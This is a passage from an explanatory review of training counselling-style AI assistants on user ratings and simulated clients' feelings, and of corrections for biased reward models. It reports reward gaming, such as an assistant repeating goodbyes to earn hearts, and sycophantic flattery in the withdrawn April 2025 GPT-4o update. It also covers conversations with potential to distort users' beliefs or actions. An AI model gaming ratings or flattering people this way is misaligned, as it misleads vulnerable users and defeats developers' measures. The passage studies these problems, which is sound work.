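The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices, so it doesn't show whether users found the replies less useful. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. The paper's introduction describes a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that gain had the 16% drop in helpfulness.

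The 28% increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person can send many prompts, and someone who likes giving hearts may give several.

The clearest case of reward gaming was saying goodbye, which raised the model's score without making it better at the job. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the training data, because people often use hearts to end a conversation warmly. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one of the paper's examples, a user is having a bad day. The reply with the higher predicted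 chance of a heart offers reassurance and a list of resources, while the other asks what is on the user's mind.

But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain. The third version produced about 20,800 more "bye" messages per million than the first. If each was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the uses that most resemble peer counselling.

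Training on hearts taught the assistant to end conversations early. A reward based on ratings of whole sessions might instead teach it to keep people talking, since longer sessions on 7 Cups got higher ratings. Neither habit depends on whether the person still needs help. The length of individual replies hardly changed on Meta AI, partly because the team had made sure beforehand that the heart model scored long replies little higher than short ones.

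A reward model can predict user ratings very accurately and still be a poor guide to whether replies are true or safe. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained on hearts, the heart model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

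### Training on a simulated client's feelings

Real users give few ratings, so several teams now train empathetic assistants on a simulated person's feelings instead. The most detailed example is *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays someone with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish. After each reply, it works out how the reply made that person feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and

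reward = emotion score at the end / 100.

The assistant's instructions were to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. Solving the friend's problem wasn't a goal.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on this reward. Its average emotion score on test conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended very badly fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematical ability hardly changed.

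Training rewarded that same score, and DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and the test. The team therefore had a language model rate five skills separately, including empathy, insight into the person's needs and the quality of suggestions. All five improved, which is encouraging, but two language models may favour the same kinds of reply. Trained counsellors or real clients would be a more independent check.

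The change in style is also hard to interpret. Praise and deeper empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Wang, Ma and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but it could equally be a move towards whatever DeepSeek-V3 predicts a distressed person will enjoy. On 7 Cups, praise was associated with higher ratings but had no detectable link with later symptoms, so a large increase in praise isn't clear evidence that an assistant has become more useful.

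The paper calls its rewards "verifiable" because the simulator reaches each score through fixed reasoning steps, though the word usually means that a program can confirm the answer. Anyone can check that the simulator followed the steps, but not that a real person would have felt what the score implies.

The team built a more demanding simulated user, which was more reserved and accepted 33% of the assistant's strategies, compared with 52% for the easier one. Assistants trained with the demanding user did worse, even when tested with it (44.7, compared with 59.6 for the assistant trained with the easier user). They also got worse at offering solutions, probably because few conversations got far enough for advice to be welcome. This is a problem because real clients may be more like the demanding user.

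Other projects change when the reward arrives or what it covers:

- *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) includes a comparison model trained on emotion scores from GPT-4o-mini. Each reply gets credit for how the person feels over the next few turns as well as immediately.
- *EIBench* (2026) rewards each turn that leaves a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, so one good moment doesn't earn credit for a whole conversation.
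- *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) adds a second reward for moving through the stages of counselling. An improvement in the client's mood earns up to 1 point and a step forward earns 0.5, with more if the client is feeling well at the time.
- *PsychePass* (2026) drops the client's feelings altogether. Simulated clients test particular counselling skills at set points, the models compete in a tournament, and the results become the reward.

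The last two are the most relevant to whether skill improves along with satisfaction, because they don't assume that it will. If a client's mood reliably indicated good counselling, there would be little need to reward the stages separately. Both change what the assistant aims for, but they rely on simulated clients, so they don't show whether real people benefit.

### When GPT-4o fills in the satisfaction scale

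In *PSY-STEP*, GPT-4o plays the client and then completes a 14-item questionnaire about how the session felt. The paper calls this questionnaire the Session Rating Scale but cites the Session Reactions Scale-3. The items cover helpful reactions, such as feeling understood, and hindering ones, such as feeling stuck. *PSY-STEP* used the scores only to evaluate STEPPER, its counselling model. STEPPER's training rewarded empathy, clarity and following the plan, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

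GPT-4o also scored the counsellors' skills on a scale that therapists use. The table compares STEPPER with GPT-4o acting as the counsellor.

| Score from GPT-4o | GPT-4o as counsellor | STEPPER before preference training | STEPPER after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful reactions (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.66 | 3.68 |
| Felt understood and supported (1–5) | 4.72 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Interpersonal skill (0–6) | 5.63 | 5.81 | 5.85 |
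| Choice of strategy (0–6) | 2.58 | 4.69 | 4.75 |
| Guiding clients to their own conclusions (0–6) | 3.94 | 5.00 | 4.94 |

The counsellor's strategy barely affected whether the simulated client felt supported. GPT-4o scored 2.58 for strategy and STEPPER scored 4.75, but their support scores differed by only 0.06. The full set of helpful reactions separates them better because it also covers things like new insights and coping skills. A developer who must use a satisfaction scale would do better with one that covers several specific reactions than with a single question about support.

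Preference training made little difference to any of these scores. Human experts compared 150 of the conversations and generally preferred STEPPER to its rivals. Their overall choices were more closely related to its strategy and guidance than to its interpersonal skill. This comparison is the most independent evidence of skill in any of these projects, but the experts were reading transcripts of sessions with a simulated client.

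An AI-completed scale has some advantages over real ratings. Every simulated client answers, so there is no non-response bias. Every counselling model also meets the same 324 clients, so no model scores higher because it got easier clients. That matters because the client's attitude affected the scores about as much as the choice of counsellor did. STEPPER's score for helpful reactions was 3.93 with engaged clients and 3.48 with resistant ones.

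But no real client took part in these sessions. GPT-4o's agreement that it feels "emotionally relieved" is a prediction of what a person with that profile might answer. The same problem affects scales that look like outcome measures. In *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (2025), a language model estimates how a client would probably score on a mood questionnaire after each session. Real clients' mood scores can contradict their satisfaction ratings, as they sometimes did on 7 Cups. When a language model generates both, they may agree simply because the model predicts better moods for satisfied clients.

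Simulated clients are also too easy to help. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) criticises current versions for revealing too much too soon, accepting new views of their problems without resistance and resolving deep issues in one session. Such clients would probably rate many counsellors higher than real clients would.

Kirk and colleagues tested simulated raters by having GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants in the same experiment. GPT-4o put the four assistants in roughly the right order overall, but it predicted a given person's choices much less accurately than that person's own earlier choices did. It also favoured replies in certain positions on the screen more strongly than people did. Scores like those in *PSY-STEP* may therefore help developers choose between counselling models, but they are weak evidence of how any particular client would react.

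More realistic simulators may narrow that gap. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on records of real conversations to produce a user's private thoughts and a rating at every turn (*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*). As a source of rewards, it worked as well as a separate AI judge and cut the computing needed for training by more than half. But real users also reward flattery, so a simulator that copied their ratings more accurately would still teach the assistant to flatter.

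## What ratings from users of deployed assistants have shown

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that had been trained partly on users' ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. OpenAI attributed less of the flattery to the ratings than some outside commentators did.

### The GPT-4o update

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with details of the training and testing. It acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

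OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

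Neither account gives the weights, but an invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can together favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals scores the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If only one new signal is added, with a fifth of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so a team that tested each change separately would approve both. If both are added, with a fifth of the weight each, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

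According to the first account, OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models how to behave, so probably only this particular reward was new in April.

Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model, thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

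The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on such a test even if its replies have become worse. Ratings would still influence a company's models if it stopped training on them but kept using them to choose between candidates. That influence would be much weaker, since the company would be picking from a few finished models instead of adjusting one over thousands of steps.

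The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback probably contributed to the problem but also helped to expose it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the feedback that weekend consisted of thumbs ratings or written complaints.

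OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give expert testers more say. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. In the first account, it said it would weight feedback heavily towards long-term user satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction could help if people come to regret following flattering advice, but someone who has relied on a flattering assistant for months may still be very satisfied with it.

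### What others concluded

Outside commentators gave the ratings a larger role. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025), the problem seemed to stem from the thumbs buttons. It also cited the technology writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the deeper problem was that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". Anderson and colleagues take the rollback as a sign that such flattery is more than a rare edge case.

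These are reasonable inferences, but OpenAI's statements don't establish them. The company named the thumbs reward as one of several changes and said only that it had "likely" amplified the result. To measure the reward's contribution, OpenAI would have to retrain the update without it, and the company reports no such test in either account. It also doesn't say in either account that it trained the model to keep people chatting, although usage patterns did count in the A/B test.

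Noshin and colleagues found that users were still objecting to ChatGPT's flattery after the rollback, in Reddit posts from the second half of 2025. Anderson and colleagues point out that users also complained when the assistant became colder. A developer who responded to the loudest complaints could swing between flattery and coldness.

### Disempowerment potential on Claude.ai

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for what they call "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

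AI models screened the conversations, which protected users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. In a validation test, this step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of a problem. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a minor factual error counts as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot as severe.

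More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The results are better evidence of broad patterns than of exact rates, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

Severe potential was rare. In its summary of the research, Anthropic puts it at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Some users had also become emotionally attached to Claude, and they most often used it as a substitute therapist.

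None of these figures measures how many people were harmed. Sharma and colleagues note that even a visit to a doctor has disempowerment potential, because the patient depends on the doctor's knowledge and decisions. They also found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and that actions had been in 0.018%. The true rates may be higher, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

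### How users rated these conversations

The ratings come from a separate set of conversations. Claude.ai users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under each reply, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Unlike Meta's heart, the two buttons distinguish users who disliked a reply from users who didn't react.

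| What the classifiers found | Thumbs-up rate compared with the 79.8% baseline |
|---|---|
| Potential for false beliefs | Higher |
| Potential for value judgements that aren't the user's own | Higher |
| Potential for actions against the user's values | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs of a value judgement that wasn't the user's own | Substantially lower |
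| Signs of an action against the user's values | Substantially lower |

The rows on potential cover moderate and severe cases. The paper's text gives the direction of each difference but not its size, though no rate can exceed this baseline by more than about 20 percentage points. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't simply due to people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

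The results for signs of actual distortion are partly circular, because the classifiers relied on remarks that themselves suggest how satisfied the user was. They identified regretted actions from remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write that are unlikely to click thumbs-up. They identified adopted false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is already a compliment. Even so, the contrast shows that users can report only the harms they recognise. A user who sent a message that Claude drafted and saw it go badly can report the mistake, but one who now believes in a conspiracy theory doesn't know there is anything to report.

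### Other explanations for the higher ratings

The table shows how people rated conversations that had already taken place. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on such feedback could create bad incentives, but their data don't show whether training on ratings produced any of the Claude replies they studied.

Users' requests could explain much of the association. Users in these conversations often asked Claude "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and accepted the answer with little resistance. Someone who wants a verdict and gets one will probably be pleased, however the model was trained. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has been declining with each generation of its models, yet disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations. It therefore considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient.

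Users choose which conversations to rate, as clients do on 7 Cups, so ratings can differ even when satisfaction doesn't. Suppose users are satisfied with 80% of 10,000 ordinary conversations and 80% of 10,000 flattering ones. Dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 3% of the time in both groups. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 2% of the time after an ordinary conversation, but 4% of the time after a flattering one because it felt more personal. The ordinary conversations get 160 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down (73% positive), while the flattering ones get 320 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down (84% positive).

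Timing could also contribute to the higher ratings. The share of thumbs-up rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential also became more common, especially from about June. Conversations with that potential were therefore more recent on average. If they were twice as common from June 2025 onwards, and users rated them exactly like others from the same month, their thumbs-up rate would still be 80.7%, almost a point above the baseline. This difference is small, but the paper's description of the comparison doesn't mention adjusting for it.

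Shared trends are a bigger problem for another of the paper's results. Among rated conversations about mental health, disempowerment potential was higher in months when the topic was more popular (correlation 0.92). Two quantities that both rise over 14 months will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Sharma and colleagues say they can't rule out such explanations.

### A test of a preference model

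Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, favours disempowering replies. The model they used was trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a message that could draw a bad reply, such as a user asking the assistant to confirm a suspicion. The team kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering replies from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering. For each conversation, the team drew some of the replies at random, kept the one the preference model scored highest, and checked whether drawing more replies changed how often the kept reply was disempowering.

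They compared the result with two artificial models, one that always avoided disempowering replies and one that always chose them. If p is the chance that any single reply is disempowering and the team draws N replies, the chance that the selected reply is disempowering is

p^N for the model that avoids them, and 1 − (1 − p)^N for the model that chooses them.

With p at 50% and four replies, these are about 6% and 94%. A model with no preference either way would stay at 50%.

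The real preference model gave similar results to one with no preference. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. This is more reassuring than the thumbs ratings, which appear to reward such replies. But a developer who relied on the preference model alone would keep whatever tendency the assistant already had to disempower users.

The classifications are also debatable. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop working and eat immediately. The other gives nearly the same advice but adds that the user knows their own body best, and ends with a question. Opus classed the first reply as disempowering. The preference model scored the first 0.838 and the second −0.139, which under the Bradley-Terry formula would give the first a 73% chance of being preferred.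 Many people would also prefer the first reply, since the user had asked for a decision about lunch.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the grader sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason. Such random errors would make any preference model look more neutral than it is. The prompts were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so the test doesn't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

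### How companies say they use ratings

Han and colleagues at Meta value hearts because they are a practical signal at scale and because the heart model's scores closely follow what users do. They recommend using those scores to decide which changes to release, but only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and safety. They warn that the heart model, used alone, would give too much weight to "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone".

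OpenAI defended thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a good reason to read the conversations users disliked, but a weaker reason to reward every thumbs-up. Users can also give a thumbs-down to a reply that rightly disagrees with them.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had "changed how we use feedback", but it did not explain what had changed in training. It was also improving its measures of long-term usefulness so that it relied less on whether people liked an answer in the moment. It said that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, but that it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that they find it useful. Return visits are as ambiguous here as on 7 Cups, because people may come back out of dependence.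 Anderson and colleagues argue that retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better for the user.

For emotional conversations, OpenAI relied partly on more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, who helped it write scoring guides for long conversations. The company also said that when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than give an answer. Some users will want an answer, so this policy may lower ChatGPT's ratings.

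Anthropic has described a way to use rated conversations without using the ratings as a reward. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18% compared with 9%).

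Anthropic used these patterns to write synthetic conversations about relationships for training. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's constitution. This part of the training did not use users' approval, but the grader may share some of the assistant's faults.

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback buttons. It selected conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them from partway through. This is harder than starting a new conversation because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much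 of the improvement came from the new training data.

The company also wants to interview people some time after they asked Claude for guidance, because the transcripts seldom show what they did next or whom they would have asked instead of Claude.

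## Which corrections to satisfaction-based rewards have been tested

Researchers have proposed several corrections to rating-based rewards. Some change how the reward model scores replies, and others change what people judge or when they judge it. Most of the tests used general chat, maths problems or shopping advice, so even a clear success doesn't show that a correction would help people who bring an assistant their personal problems.

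### Penalties for length and style

The simplest correction takes points off long replies:

corrected reward = original reward − λ × (tokens in the reply / 100).

A token is a word or part of a word, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on this reward with λ at 0, 4 and 8.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
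|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The length penalty shortened replies as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. A likely reason is that caveats such as "I may be wrong" add words, and reward models already tend to prefer replies that sound sure. Training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same even with the penalty, so a developer who checked only those questions and reply length would have considered the correction a success.

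A length penalty might also encourage an assistant to take the user's side, because it takes fewer words to tell someone they did nothing wrong than to explain how the other person might see it. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and posts. In the training experiment, however, the penalty didn't significantly increase sycophancy.

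Some corrections for length bias overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between a wrong answer to a maths question and a correct one that was either concise or padded to nearly 500 words. The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

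*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, because 50 extra words may raise a short reply's score more than a long one's. It reports improvements on several benchmarks. Fein and colleagues instead change the list of numbers that a reward model computes for each reply before scoring it. They compare the lists for long and short versions of the same correct answers, find the average difference, and remove that component from every reply's list. When they used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 replies to general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In maths, the chosen answers were correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%.

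*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for length, paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. Exclamation marks became more common when Meta trained its assistant on users' heart reactions. A correction could remove them, but if users like the cheerfulness, the assistant can express it in other ways.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a correction removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. In five, the correction made results worse in at least one setting. Twelve reported better results after training or selection but didn't track enough other habits, and the remaining 13 didn't measure whether results improved after training or selection. The team also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can show whether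 a correction removed a bias without shifting it, because training changes which replies the assistant writes. They recommend testing a corrected reward on at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

### When length or rapport is part of the help

Longer replies can get higher ratings because they contain more help. In that case length is a mediator, and a correction that removes the whole association between length and ratings also removes some of the reward for that help.

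Suppose a client asks how to get support tonight. One reply gives a crisis line's number in 50 words. Another takes 150 words because it also explains who will answer and what they will ask, which makes a frightened person more likely to call. Raters value that explanation, but they also add 0.4 points per 100 words for length alone.

| | Short reply | Longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1.4 | 2.0 |
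| Appeal of length alone | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Original score | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Penalty of 1 point per 100 words | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Corrected score | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The longer reply originally scores one point higher per 100 extra words, so a developer who wants to remove any link between score and length subtracts one point per 100 words. The replies then tie, although the longer one is more useful. The right penalty is 0.4 points per 100 words, the part of the difference that comes from length alone. The developer can't work this out from the ratings and would have to vary length while keeping the content the same.

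Correcting for rapport also risks discounting good counselling. A client who feels understood may mention for the first time that they have been saving up pills, and the correction would give the volunteer no credit for helping the client disclose this.

### Causal reward models

Causal reward models are meant to ignore features that go with high ratings but don't make a reply better. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have the developer name such a feature, then train the reward model to give a similar spread of scores to replies with and without it. For length, they sort replies into bands and aim for a similar spread in each band. A second version does this separately for the replies that annotators preferred and those they rejected, so a feature that is more common in preferred replies can still go with higher scores overall.

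This was tested on sycophancy by adding "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones. After training with an ordinary reward model, the assistant used the phrase in all 50 sampled replies to 92.67% of the test questions. The first causal version of the reward model reduced that share to 62.64%, and the second reduced it to 19.78%.

But the user in these questions had always suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The test shows that the method can stop a reward model from rewarding a stock phrase, but not that it can tell flattery from deserved agreement. The second version was also less reliable elsewhere. In a test on film reviews that mentioned a particular topic, such as the music, the assistant trained with it correctly classified about 58% as positive or negative, compared with 74% with the ordinary reward model and 88% with the first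 causal version. On restaurant and shoe reviews, the second version did better than the ordinary model.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that doesn't require the developer to name the feature it corrects for. The method splits the reward model's internal description of a reply into two parts. Only one part affects the score, and training removes from the other anything that predicts preferences. When the team added "Sure, here is the response:" mostly to preferred replies, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points on test data similar to its training data, while their model's fell by 1.7 points. The team treats the phrase as a form of sycophancy, though it neither agrees with the user nor flatters them. The paper leaves multi-turn conversations to future work, so the method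 is untested where an assistant could earn better ratings by changing the subject.

Causal methods also can't separate what causes a good rating from what helps the person. Cheng and colleagues assigned replies at random in their experiments and found that endorsing people's behaviour caused higher ratings. A method that kept only the true causes of ratings would therefore keep endorsement, unless the developer declared it irrelevant in advance.

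Papadatos and Freedman do target sycophancy by name. They trained a small classifier to detect it from the reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score:

corrected reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score.

In the poem test with UltraRM's corrected reward, choosing from more comments reduced flattery instead of increasing it. According to the paper, such classifiers can be brittle, and the method needs access to the reward model's internals.

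In a harder test, Fein and colleagues took questions that each of five reward models could answer correctly on its own and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The team couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. In counselling, a client who says "I think I was unfair to my sister" may well be right, and a general penalty on agreement would make the assistant less likely to say so.

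### Comparing replies to the same message

Comparing two replies to the same message removes most of the effect of the message's difficulty and the rater's leniency, but not the effects of a reply's length, warmth or agreement with the client. Developers can reduce these remaining effects by constructing pairs of replies that differ as little as possible.

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to practise conversation with autistic children. When a child gives a wrong answer, the therapy these models follow calls for neutral feedback and another try, without praise. The team took replies that affirmed the mistake and had a language model rewrite only the words that needed to change. An expert removed pairs of original and rewritten replies that broke the therapy's rules, which left 912 pairs for training. Training put extra weight on the words that differed within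 a pair and less on the words the two replies shared.

The resulting replies avoided sycophancy 90.90% of the time, averaged over three models and three judges (two AI models and a human expert). The figure was about 84% for standard training on the same pairs and about 62% for training on good examples alone. The result is encouraging because a clinical rule defined the mistake and the human expert broadly agreed with the AI judges. But no autistic children took part, and the test covered only two kinds of mistake: affirming a wrong answer and following the child off topic. Flattery is harder to isolate in a supportive conversation, where it may lie in what the assistant leaves out.

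*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers labelled as ties to the reward model's training data. Both answers in a pair were written for one question and are then attached to an unrelated one. Neither answers the new question, so the model learns not to prefer the one with neater bullet points. This teaches it to ignore style in irrelevant replies, but may not stop it from preferring the more flattering of two relevant replies to a distressed client.

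A correction that works across many prompts can still fail among replies to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction that reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured short replies after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before, whichever direction that had been in. Training and selection usually compare replies to the same prompt, so the second result matters more.

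Comparing ratings from the same person removes stable differences in how generously people rate, much as comparing Crisis Text Line counsellors within the same shift removes differences in their clients. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of three assistants showed that comparing ratings from the same person doesn't remove the effect of a liking for flattery.

### Asking for the rating later

A person who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and an assistant can raise the rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called hindsight simulation. After each conversation, an AI model simulates what the user decides and what happens next, and the evaluator sees this before rating the advice. False promises can't improve the simulated outcome, because it depends on the facts and the user's decision.

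The team trained shopping assistants this way, with a language model as the evaluator. They then recruited 200 people to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Half used an assistant trained on immediate judgements and half used one trained on hindsight judgements. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

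| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The value of a decision was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one led to much worse decisions. For the assistant trained on immediate judgements, these ratings had no reliable link with the value of the decision, but for the other assistant the link was clear. Training on ratings may therefore make them less informative.

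This is some of the strongest evidence for any of these corrections, because real people made the decisions and the outcome had a definite answer. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies. Advice about whether to leave a partner can't be checked the way a television's 8K resolution can be checked against a product list. A simulator would have to predict how both people would react, and current simulated clients are too easy to help. The assistant couldn't influence the simulator's errors through its promises, but it would still learn from those errors.

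Hindsight also helps only with harms that people later recognise. On a general sycophancy test where lower scores are better, the hindsight method lowered the original model's score only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate judgements raised it to 0.700.

### Adding symptom and follow-up measures

A service could also wait for real outcomes and combine them with the rating:

reward = w × rating + (1 − w) × (symptoms before − symptoms after),

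with both parts on a common scale and w setting the weight of the rating. Anderson and colleagues argue that developers should reward delayed results such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals, some of which existing questionnaires can measure. This would address the gap between feeling better about a chat and getting better. Their paper is an argument and doesn't test such a reward.

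Meta ran the closest test with real users. It combined heart reactions with helpfulness and safety scores, but helpfulness still fell when hearts had the most weight. Adding a second measure protects users only if it has enough weight and covers what the first one misses.

Symptom scores are also noisy. Suppose PHQ-2 scores at follow-up have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one assistant leaves clients 0.1 points better off than another. That is close to the 0.126-point difference that Yang, Fang and colleagues found between chatting on 7 Cups and not chatting at all. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a study needs about

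2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.1² ≈ 3,500

people per assistant with a follow-up score. If only 5% of clients fill in the questionnaire twice, that means about 70,000 clients per assistant. A large company could manage this for two finished assistants, but not for every small change during training.

Training on the result is harder still, because a single score two weeks later has to account for every reply in between. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and expect training to revert to whatever signal is plentiful. A developer could train a model to predict follow-up scores from transcripts, but the model might score sympathy as harmful, since clients who are about to get worse tend to receive more of it. Researchers could try the Heckman correction for missing follow-ups, but it would require the same assumptions as on 7 Cups.

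### Adding clinicians' criteria

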